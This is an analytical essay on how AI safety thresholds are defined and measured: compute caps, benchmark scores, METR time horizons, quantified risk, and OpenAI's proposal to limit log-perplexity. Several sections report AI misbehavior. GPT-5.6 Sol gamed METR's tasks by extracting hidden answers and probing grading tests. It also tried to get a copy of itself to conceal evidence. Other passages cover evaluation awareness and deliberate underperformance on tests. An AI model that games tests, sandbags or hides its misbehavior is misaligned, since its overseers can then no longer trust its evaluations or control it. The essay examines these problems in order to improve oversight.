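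xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February of that year, shows how such a limit begins. For a test of practical laboratory skills in virology, it gives the threshold as "X% (e.g. 15%)", next to an average score of 22.1 percent for expert virologists. The reference score is a good idea, because it tells readers what the number means. The X still had to become a number.

The framework that followed in August 2025 included limits on model behavior. According to the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and had a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. An extremely capable model could meet both conditions. The post calls the thresholds nearly meaningless as evidence of safety, and it is hard to see why lying just under half the time should be acceptable.

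The post also describes how xAI applied the honesty limit to a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. xAI wrote that the MASK results raised no serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant. The limit had no exception for coding models. So a company can set a clear number and still exercise discretion by deciding that the number does not matter in a particular case.

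xAI has replaced that framework twice, in December 2025 and on 30 June 2026. In the latest version, xAI (2026) undertakes to carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year and expects "significant changes" to the framework as its models improve. The 2025 figures are therefore examples of drafting, and nobody should cite them as xAI's present limits.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) was still quoting the 2024 version of Magic's policy in January 2026. One of the policy's cyber thresholds is a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to discover new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. OpenAI's 2023 framework had a similar figure, a more than twofold gain in productivity on key cyber tasks. The company later dropped it, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why. No benchmark produces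 these numbers, so someone has to estimate what the attack costs with and without the model, and two evaluators could easily disagree by a factor of ten.

#### One model, two scores

Even a true test score depends on how the test is set up. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, each solved by at least some of the people who tried it (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the tasks to the model and carries out its moves. It scored 99.9 percent with another harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view. If a company had set a limit of 80 percent, the model would have been within it when tested with the standard harness and over it when tested with the other.

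The foundation uses the 62.7 percent figure to compare Astra with other models, which makes sense for a ranking. For a safety limit, the higher figure is a better measure of what the model can do, since an attacker would use whatever harness worked best. Requiring the same harness for every model makes the scores comparable, but they may be far too low. Asking each company to use its best harness brings the scores closer to the models' full ability, but makes the limit easier to meet for a company that builds a poor one.

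Anterola and colleagues propose a common cyber threshold that fixes both the harness and the token budget. The test is a 32-step takeover of the simulated corporate network mentioned above. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model completed the whole attack at a rate "distinguishable from zero". In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed it in none of 10 attempts. Two months later, GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues prefer zero to a figure such as 5 percent because nobody has to defend the choice of zero.

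They also try to prevent the verdict from depending on one lucky attempt by applying their rule only if the lower end of an exact confidence interval for the completion rate is above zero. But a single success is enough to lift the lower end above zero, so the verdict can still depend on one attempt. It also depends on how many attempts the drafter prescribes, since a model that rarely succeeds is more likely to do so at least once in 50 tries than in 10.

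#### Tests that wear out or contain mistakes

Like OpenAI, Anterola and colleagues reject tests that models have outgrown. They exclude Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, because the best models already solve about 93 percent of it. They also found that a test's name can be ambiguous. The full version of CyberGym has 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws, and the top score on it was about 20 percent, while OpenAI reported 81.8 percent for GPT-5.5 on a subset, using its own harness. A limit of "50 percent on CyberGym" would mean little unless it specified the version and the harness.

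Other tests contain mistakes that go unnoticed for years. SWE-bench Verified asks models to repair real software, and a program checks each repair. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4 percent had faulty checks that rejected correct repairs, and that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September, as it explains in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

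The 138 problems were 27.6 percent of the benchmark, so the faulty ones OpenAI found make up about 16 percent of it. A model that repaired everything correctly, but never in the particular way the faulty checks required, would score about 84 percent. If a company had promised to stop at 90 percent, that model would not have triggered the promise, but a weaker model that remembered the published repairs might have.

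### Task length

A score of 70 percent means little to someone who has not seen the test. METR's time horizon is easier to grasp, because it expresses a model's ability in human working time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the set-up: METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, and records how consistently it completes each one. METR then fits a curve to the results, on the assumption that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In simplified form:

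> chance of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b is how steeply the chance of success falls as t increases, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, because the chance is one half when t equals h. A horizon of 10 hours means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 10 hours, regardless of how long the model takes.

A limit such as "a time horizon of 10 hours" is incomplete without a success rate, because a model's horizon depends heavily on the rate chosen. If b is 0.7 (an invented value), a model with a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours has an 80 percent horizon of only about 1 hour 23 minutes.

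Time horizons are most relevant to worries about AI systems that work alone for long periods, for instance on AI research. They provide little information about biology, because the tasks are in software. They also have wide margins of error. METR estimated the horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, but considered anything from 75 to 350 minutes plausible.

The method largely failed with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its usual harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. The result changed enormously depending on how METR treated these attempts.

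| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval | Ceiling of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Kept |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Broken |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Broken |

The intervals make compliance even harder to judge, because the one for the lowest reading extends up to the 40-hour ceiling and the one for the middle reading starts well below it. METR does not regard any of the three readings as a robust measurement. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it had already warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can reliably measure compliance with a 40-hour ceiling.

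METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure is sensible for research, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the work. In a capability limit, however, the rule gives companies a reason not to train cheating out of their models, because detected cheating shortens a model's measured horizon and makes it easier to stay under the ceiling. Counting cheating as success credits the model with long software projects that it never completed. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

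METR did conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, could not fully automate AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. I find the conclusion reasonable, but it is a judgment, and a company bound only by a 40-hour ceiling could not have used a judgment to avoid the limit.

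### Probability and severity of harm

Compute, test scores and task length are proxies for harm, while a risk threshold limits the harm itself, stated as a probability and a severity. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that an AI system must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage.

Other industries have long set numerical limits on risk. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has publicly set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk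 AI. Companies have not filled this gap. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI zero on whether it states its risk tolerance as a numerical probability and severity. In 2025, xAI defined a catastrophic event as one with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but a complete risk threshold also needs a probability.

#### More principled, but harder to estimate

Koessler and colleagues call risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, mainly because risk is what society cares about. A company cannot meet a risk threshold by limiting a harmless ability. Regulators can also use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for cyberattacks and biological weapons. If they set capability levels for each field separately, they may tolerate far more danger in one than in the other without noticing. Setting a threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing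 its results, that the risk was acceptable.

The objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes have never happened. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. A company that must stay below a threshold has an incentive to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty lets it do so without lying outright.

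Choosing the acceptable level is no easier. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The acceptable level also depends on which hazards it covers. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards in a rocket launch, and now allow 100 in a million for all three together. Applying the newer figure to a single hazard would allow more than three times the risk that the old rule did.

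For these reasons, the paper recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Estimating risk is still a problem, but companies can work on it in advance, when less depends on the answer.

#### Putting a figure on harm

Anterola and colleagues use a simple formula for the expected harm from one kind of attack:

> expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

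Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If an AI model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 percent, the expected harm rises to $225 million. The model has added $125 million, which exceeds a company limit of $100 million in added harm. If the new success rate is 2.5 percent instead, the model adds $87.5 million, which is within the limit. Whether the company complies therefore depends on a difference of half a percentage point, which nobody can observe before release.

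With real data the uncertainty is much larger. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Using other inputs chosen for illustration, they calculate that to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer of a model able to carry out whole attacks would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of the level under public access. The same calculation gives about 7.5 percent at the low end of the interval and 0.75 percent at the high end. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any figure.

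Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to get better inputs by asking experts. They built nine models of cyberattacks and estimated how much more harm attackers could do with an AI system that solved particular benchmark tasks. For one ransomware scenario, they recruited nine cybersecurity experts, who gave estimates, discussed them, and then estimated again. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the starting figure for attackers without it. The team also used a language model to simulate experts, and the human estimates of the added risk were sometimes more than ten times higher than the simulated ones.

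The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. It publishes them because a specific figure lets experts say exactly which part they dispute. This seems to me the best argument for quantifying risk now, and it does not require anyone to write the result into a limit.

#### The Bayesian-network proposal

Jackson and colleagues at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity want to organize such estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each arrow shows that one variable affects the probability of another. An analyst gives every variable a starting probability and adds new evidence as it arrives. The network then updates the other probabilities.

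Their example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. The variables include how realistic the messages are, how well attackers can tailor them, and how much of the work they can automate. There is data on some of these. In one experiment they cite, 54 percent of recipients clicked on links in messages from a fully automated system. The rate was about the same for messages by human experts and 12 percent for ordinary phishing.

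A network with only two variables is enough to show the method (the figures are invented). An analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a new model writes phishing messages as well as an expert. If it does, she puts the chance that phishing losses double within a year at 60 percent, and if it does not, at 10 percent. The overall chance of doubling is

> 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25

Testers then try the model, and their results persuade her that it almost certainly writes at expert level, with a probability of 90 percent. The overall chance rises to

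> 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55

If the company had promised to keep this chance below 50 percent, the test result would require it to act. A critic can see that the result depends mostly on the 60 percent figure, propose another figure, and recalculate. This is better than arguing about the word "meaningful", but the 60 percent is still somebody's opinion. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, that experts often disagree, and that security companies may exaggerate threats in the reports analysts rely on. Someone also has to keep revising the network as attackers and defenders change their methods. Society would still have to decide whether 50 percent is the right limit, because no network can determine that.

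### When the model recognizes the test

Some models already show evaluation awareness, which makes low scores hard to interpret. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. In controlled experiments, some models have deliberately underperformed on chosen topics when instructed or trained to, and some have done so after learning that a high score would have consequences they were trying to avoid. These experiments don't show how often models hold back in ordinary tests, and a model that did it well would be hard to catch.

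If a model holds back during tests, training compute is the only one of the four numbers unaffected, since the chips perform the same number of operations whatever the model does. Test scores and measured time horizons both come out too low, so a company may believe its model is under a ceiling that it has in fact passed. A company may also wrongly believe it is within a limit on bad behavior, such as xAI's limit on the rate of answers to restricted queries, if its model behaves better when it recognizes a test. Risk estimates are affected indirectly, because they can depend on test results. Murray and colleagues derive theirs partly from benchmarks, so if a model hides an ability from the benchmark, the estimated harm will also be too low.

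METR took some reassurance from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more concerned if future models appear to misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. It thinks a traditional test before release cannot determine whether models have improved or are hiding their misbehavior.

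## Perplexity as a common threshold: OpenAI's proposal of November 2026

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki proposed that AI developers base shared limits on log-perplexity, a model's average error when it predicts text it has not seen. A developer can measure this before training the model to follow instructions or use tools. Log-perplexity also falls when algorithms improve, so a limit on it would not loosen over time as a cap on training compute does. In an essay of 30 November, OpenAI called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

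### How log-perplexity works

A language model reads a text one token at a time. Before each token, it gives every possible next token a probability. To score the model, a tester looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, takes the natural logarithm, reverses the sign, and averages the results over the whole text:

> log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token N)]

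N is the number of tokens, and each probability p depends on all the text before that token. A model that assigned a probability of 1 to every correct token would score 0. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply, because a correct token that the model assigned a probability of 1 percent adds 4.6 to the sum, while one it assigned 50 percent adds only 0.69.

Suppose that a model is reading a computer program, and the next three tokens turn out to be "return", "total" and a semicolon. The model had given them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Its log-perplexity on these tokens is

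> (0.693 + 1.386 + 0.223) / 3 ≈ 0.77

Researchers also call this number the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss, and measure it in nats. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss (Thomas, 2025, *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 21*). Here it is about 2.2, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens each time.

The same number also measures how well a model can compress text. A program can shrink a file by using short codes for the tokens that a model expects and long codes for the others. The ideal code for a token with probability p is −log₂ p bits long, so the three tokens above need 1 bit, 2 bits and 0.32 bits. The average is 1.1 bits per token, which is the log-perplexity divided by ln 2, so lowering the log-perplexity shrinks the compressed file in proportion.

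Good prediction can require something like understanding. If a test file checks that a function returns the right number, a model can reliably predict that number only if it can work out what the function does. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, OpenAI staff similarly argued in a 2025 discussion of how they trained GPT-4.5 that a model which compresses better also generalizes better.

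### Pachocki's argument

Developers first pretrain a model, which means training it to predict a very large body of text. They then use prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good results). In Pachocki's view, pretraining creates the model's abilities and the later stages elicit particular ones. If he is right, anyone looking for the source of new abilities should watch pretraining.

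OpenAI has done this for years by measuring perplexity on text it keeps out of the training data. The main dataset it currently uses for this is a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Private code is useful here because models are unlikely to have memorized it from the internet. The table gives the values Pachocki published and the equivalent perplexities.

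| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | "Transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An unnamed later model | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
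| Models to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities of an unknown kind |

A central point in Pachocki's case is that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which values. If new abilities appear unpredictably as the loss falls, a company that tests only for the dangers it has thought of may miss the next one. He says that OpenAI does not know what will emerge between 0.68 and 0.70 and may not be testing for it today. Benchmarks also go out of date, whereas he expects perplexity to remain informative. Most modern benchmarks would make little sense for GPT-2, and models had largely saturated the old ones by the time of GPT-4.

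He gives the mathematics results as an example of how sudden a change can be. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. When it moved to the model at about 0.76, it began getting answers to long-standing questions one after another.

He thinks the same could happen in research on AI itself, where simple ideas have often gone unnoticed for years. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports his warning of an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027". OpenAI's loss already fell much faster in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing and only partly to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to designing the latest models.

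Meanwhile, Pachocki expects the methods for auditing a model's alignment to get worse. AI will help with safety research too, but he doubts that this will be fast enough to match the possible acceleration in pretraining. His colleague Boaz Barak wrote, in a summary that Mowshowitz quotes, that better models are better at finding ideas that lower perplexity, which in turn produces better models. Barak does not think companies should race through this loop to the point where their models are too capable for them to monitor and control. One advantage Pachocki claims for a limit on perplexity is that it would apply no matter how much of the research AI systems had done.

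He therefore wants developers to commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to pass a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behavior has reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The industry would start with one limit and eventually agree on a framework for later ones.

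Pachocki gives no value for the first limit and no date for adopting it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. He offers the range from 0.68 to 0.70 as a forecast, not as a limit. He also doesn't define the milestone or say how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign in his essay or the first press report that any other developer had publicly agreed to the proposal when he made it.

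### Gains after pretraining

Pachocki lists four difficulties with the measure. The most serious is that it leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. In a passage reprinted in Mint, he admits that letting a model reason step by step leads to a "drastic increase in capabilities" but does not change its perplexity.

OpenAI's own graph shows how much this can matter. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar values, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and can do far more. He concludes that, apart from the larger model GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other work after pretraining. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the loss had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2.

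If the industry had agreed in 2023 to stop slightly below GPT-4's value, OpenAI could apparently have built something close to GPT-5.2 without breaking the agreement. Pachocki's partial answer is that GPT-4 could already make productive use of step-by-step reasoning, which prompted OpenAI to develop the models that do it well. On his account, the ability was there in 2023 and the company spent the next few years drawing it out. But a limit is meant to restrain what systems can do, and it is little reassurance that a dangerous ability was already latent in a permitted model.

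The flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 might also be partly due to measurement error. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole graph is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI concedes that its held-out dataset is small. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-4o introduced a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary than the one used by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

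A larger vocabulary usually puts more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict. If, for illustration, the new tokens were 5 percent longer on average, a model that predicted the text as well as GPT-4 did would score about 0.96, compared with GPT-4's 0.91. GPT-5.2 would then be a better predictor than it appears on the graph. This would weaken the objection that the measure missed three years of progress, but it would also mean that OpenAI's published values are not comparable even with one another.

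Mowshowitz has a further doubt about the mathematics results. He accepts Pachocki's account of what happened but points out that nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. Better reasoning training, for example, could explain much of the change at 0.76. OpenAI could separate the effect of loss from that of later training by giving several base models with different losses the same later training and comparing their results on the same problems. A graph of successive products cannot separate these effects, because the later training changed as well.

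### Choosing a value

Perplexity also has no direct link to any task that people care about, another difficulty that Pachocki lists. A drafter who sets a limit on a hacking test at least knows what a model above the limit can do, but nobody knows what a model at 0.70 can do until somebody builds one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, wrote in response to the graph that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis".

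His remark supports Pachocki's call for caution, but it also makes any particular value hard to justify. A company that proposes 0.75 can argue only that this is a little beyond the systems people have experience with and is a sensible place to stop and assess the risks, not that the danger starts at 0.74. That may be enough, since road speed limits aren't based on a speed at which driving suddenly becomes dangerous either.

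According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers say that a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate. A model can be very good at predicting a false sentence if people often write it. This is a stronger objection to using perplexity as a mark of quality than to using it as a limit, since a model that spreads errors can still be dangerous in other ways. But it is another reason not to treat perplexity as a measure of overall intelligence.

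A third difficulty on Pachocki's list concerns the bottom of the scale. No model can reach a loss of zero, because some parts of a text, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable, are impossible to predict. Nobody knows how much of the loss is unavoidable. If it is 0.50, a model at 0.75 has 0.25 of avoidable loss left, and lowering its loss to 0.70 removes a fifth of that. If it is 0.65, the same model has only 0.10 left, and the same step removes half of it. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the bottom. Limits spaced evenly at 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65 might therefore allow a modest advance at first and a much larger one later.

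Such small steps also require precise measurement, because Pachocki's next window is 0.02 wide. Suppose that the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5 nats and that OpenAI's dataset contains 20,000 tokens (both figures are invented). If the tokens were independent, the 95 percent margin of error would be about ±0.02, so the true value for a model measured at 0.70 might be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.72. With 2 million tokens, the margin would shrink to about ±0.002. Real code is repetitive, so its tokens are not independent and the true margins are wider.

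Comparing two models on the same text is more precise, because passages that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. The dataset could therefore be large enough to show that a new model is better than the last one, but too small to show that it has just passed a fixed limit.

### Tokenizers and bits per byte

Although most of these problems would arise even with only one company, the fourth difficulty Pachocki lists is comparing models from different companies. A common limit must mean the same thing for every company, but log-perplexity is an average per token, and companies use tokens of different lengths. Taylor and McCoy warn in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* that different tokenizers cause systematic differences in perplexity. Davidmanheim raised this objection to OpenAI's proposal because Anthropic's models use shorter tokens.

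Suppose three companies have models that predict the same text equally well, with identical losses per byte, but use different tokenizers. Because a lower loss means a more capable model, the companies limit capability by setting a minimum loss, in this case 0.75 nats per token.

| Average length of a token | Loss per token | Bits per byte | Floor of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 bytes | 0.72 | 0.289 | Broken |
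| 4.0 bytes | 0.80 | 0.289 | Kept |
| 4.5 bytes | 0.90 | 0.289 | Kept, with room to improve |

The rule would stop the first company and permit the other two, although all three models are equally good. The first two companies' figures differ by 0.08, four times the width of Pachocki's window from 0.68 to 0.70. A company could also give itself more room under the rule by adopting longer tokens.

Bits per byte solves this problem by dividing the error by the amount of text:

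> bits per byte = loss per token in nats / (0.693 × average bytes per token)

For the second company, this is 0.80 / (0.693 × 4.0), or about 0.289, and the other two get the same result. If the companies set the floor at 0.271 bits per byte, or 0.75 nats for a 4.0-byte token, all three would comply.

The companies would still have to agree on the text. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, object to the usual practice of reporting perplexity on a single body of held-out text, since any such text mixes different kinds of language. Their benchmark measures how well models predict each of 546 kinds. Suppose, with invented figures, that one company's model scores 0.28 bits per byte on code and 0.80 on scientific articles, while its rival's scores 0.31 and 0.74. The first model predicts code better but scientific articles worse, so the choice of text would determine which company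 reaches the limit first.

OpenAI's models probably have an advantage at predicting OpenAI's dataset, because the company's programmers have their own habits and its training data may contain other code in the same style. A rival's model could be just as capable and still predict that code less well. Under a limit, this would help the rival by making its model look further from the floor.

The parties would also have to agree on how much preceding text the model sees. A model can predict the next line of code better when it has read the whole software project than when it has read only the current file, so its loss on the same text can vary. Bits per byte is a better unit than nats per token, but it doesn't account for the choice of text, the amount of context, or the gains after pretraining.

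### Microsoft's figure and Anthropic's reply

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces that the company's model MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819. That is in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two numbers are directly comparable because Microsoft ran its model on OpenAI's evaluation dataset, with OpenAI's permission, and both models use the same tokenizer.

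Suleyman called this access to OpenAI's dataset "a special case". He expects companies will need different datasets in future and may have to report bits per byte. Microsoft's disclosure still shows that two developers can compare their models on one scale if they use the same text and tokenizer. Other companies could use the text fairly easily if OpenAI let them, but changing a tokenizer generally means retraining the model.

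The comparison also covers only the base models. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's tests that METR could not obtain a robust time horizon. The similar value for MAI-2 Base does not show whether a finished Microsoft model would also cheat that often. If the two values really are close, a floor of 0.80 would have permitted GPT-5.6 Sol.

Other early reactions mostly favored the disclosure but were more divided about the limit. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric "to track and create limits around". A colleague of hers who posts as Tenobrus was unsure that it was exactly right for pacing AI development, but thought it much better than compute because efficiency gains account for much of the acceleration in AI research. Mowshowitz called on every leading company to publish its perplexity values and argued that they need not be comparable between companies at first. At this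 stage, he cares most about how fast the number falls from one of a company's models to the next.

This use of perplexity is more modest than Pachocki's, and the evidence supports it better. Outsiders can tell from a change of 0.05 in six months, on the same text with the same tokenizer, that a company's pretraining is moving quickly, even if nobody knows what a value of 0.75 means. But such measurements would support a limit on the rate of progress more readily than a limit on the level of capability.

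Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic might not be able to publish its own values until 14 December, because securities law restricted what it could say after its recent sale of shares to the public. Anthropic published them on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, shared the company's loss curve and welcomed Pachocki's article as a valuable contribution. He plotted the two companies' losses on separate charts, and both fall over time.

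Kaplan regards loss as an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks a limit based on loss would have drawbacks that a complete system for pacing AI would have to make up for. He stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

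The omission matters especially because Kaplan wants to prevent AI systems from improving their successors without human oversight. A system that does AI research needs to write code, run experiments and decide what to try next. Much of this skill may come from reinforcement learning, and a company could improve it considerably while the system's loss stayed the same.

### How a developer could keep to the number

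Suppose the industry adopts a floor of 0.75 nats per token on a shared set of code, and a company has a base model at 0.76. The company could still build more capable systems in several ways without breaking the rule, and some of these are what a sensible business would do next.

The company could stop pretraining larger models and spend the money on reinforcement learning instead. The finished system might learn to carry out software projects that its predecessor could not, but the base model would still be at 0.76. The company could also let the system reason for longer before answering, give it better tools, or have a thousand copies divide up a job, and none of this would count under the rule.

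The company might also improve the base model in areas that the test does not cover. For example, further training on virology could make the model much better at virology without making it any better at predicting code. A test with many kinds of text would detect this if the drafters had included virology. A less honest company could remove the kind of code that appears in the test from its training data, so that a strong model would score badly. The company would probably lose some sales by doing this, because customers pay for models that are good at code.

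Changing the tokenizer would be easier. Suppose the company trains a better model that would score 0.74 with the old tokenizer, whose tokens average 4.0 bytes, and would therefore break the rule. If the new tokens average 4.2 bytes, the model scores about 0.78 and appears less capable than the model it replaces. A limit in bits per byte would prevent this.

A perplexity threshold would not settle which version of the model to measure. Pachocki concedes that progress in algorithms can blur the line between the phases of training. If a company mixes reinforcement learning into pretraining, or resumes text prediction after a round of reinforcement learning, it may be unclear when the base model is finished. The company could measure an early version at 0.76 and call all later training elicitation. A rule could require the company to report the lowest loss of any version, but later training can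 make a model better at useful work and worse at predicting ordinary text, so the most capable version may not have the lowest loss.

Better drafting can deal with the tokenizer and reduce the problem of narrow test data, but it cannot make a measure of prediction reflect gains from reinforcement learning. How much this matters depends on how much a company can improve a fixed base model, and Pachocki's own argument counts against a limit based on perplexity alone. If later training only draws out abilities that a base model already has, a floor would stop new abilities from accumulating, but companies could keep drawing out the ones in their existing models. OpenAI seems to have done this for nearly three years with GPT-4's level of pretraining. The models at 0.76 are newer, and nobody knows how much more ability later training could draw out of them.

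## Choosing between words and a number

Legislators face the same choice in ordinary law. Legal theorists call a speed limit of 70 miles per hour a rule, because drivers can know exactly what it requires before they set off. They call a duty to drive at a reasonable speed a standard, because a court settles its exact meaning only when it considers what a particular driver did. A numerical threshold is a rule in this sense, and a sufficiency standard is a standard.

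### What each form costs

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. A rule usually costs more to write, because legislators have to work out the details in advance, for example what the speed limit should be. A standard usually costs more to use, because every driver has to work out what speed is reasonable and a court has to do it again in each dispute. A rule is therefore worth the cost of writing if many people will apply it many times. If cases are rare and differ a lot, it is cheaper to set a standard and judge only the cases that come up. Rapid change also favors a standard, because legislators have to write a new rule each time the old one goes out of date.

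Suppose, with invented figures, that a numerical limit needs a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, and that a good test costs $20 million to develop and $500,000 to run on each model. A standard in words costs $1 million to draft, but an expert panel then charges $2.5 million to judge each model. The test becomes cheaper overall at the tenth model. At five models a year, that takes two years, so a test that is obsolete after one year costs more than the standard.

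| How long the test stays useful | Models judged | Total cost with the test | Total cost with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | $22.5 million | $13.5 million |
| 2 years | 10 | $25 million | $26 million |
| 3 years | 15 | $27.5 million | $38.5 million |

By this reckoning, numerical thresholds look better suited to frontier AI if the drafter counts the decisions that apply a limit instead of the models it covers. Two facts seem to count against them: only a handful of companies build models near the limits at issue, and OpenAI had to retire two of its cyber tests before it evaluated Astra. But someone has to apply a limit between releases too. Anthropic's first policy, as Kasirzadeh describes it, required an evaluation each time compute grew fourfold, so a company that scaled up a hundredfold had to apply the limit at least three times along the way. A limit on development needs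 checking during training, and every rival that has accepted it has to work out what it means.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to do what a law intends if they can cheaply find out what it requires before they act. This matters a great deal to a company about to commit a year's supply of chips to one training run. If it learns only afterwards that a panel considers the model too capable, it has wasted the money it spent on the run and has a strong reason to contest the decision.

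Kaplow notes that when a rule catches harmless cases and misses dangerous ones, a common complaint about rules, the cause may be the law's simplicity rather than its form. A cap of 10^26 operations on training compute treats a weather-forecasting model the same as a hacking model because the cap has only one variable. A rule with separate limits for different abilities would produce fewer such errors, though it would take more work to write. Comparing a crude threshold with a subtle standard therefore makes standards look better than they are.

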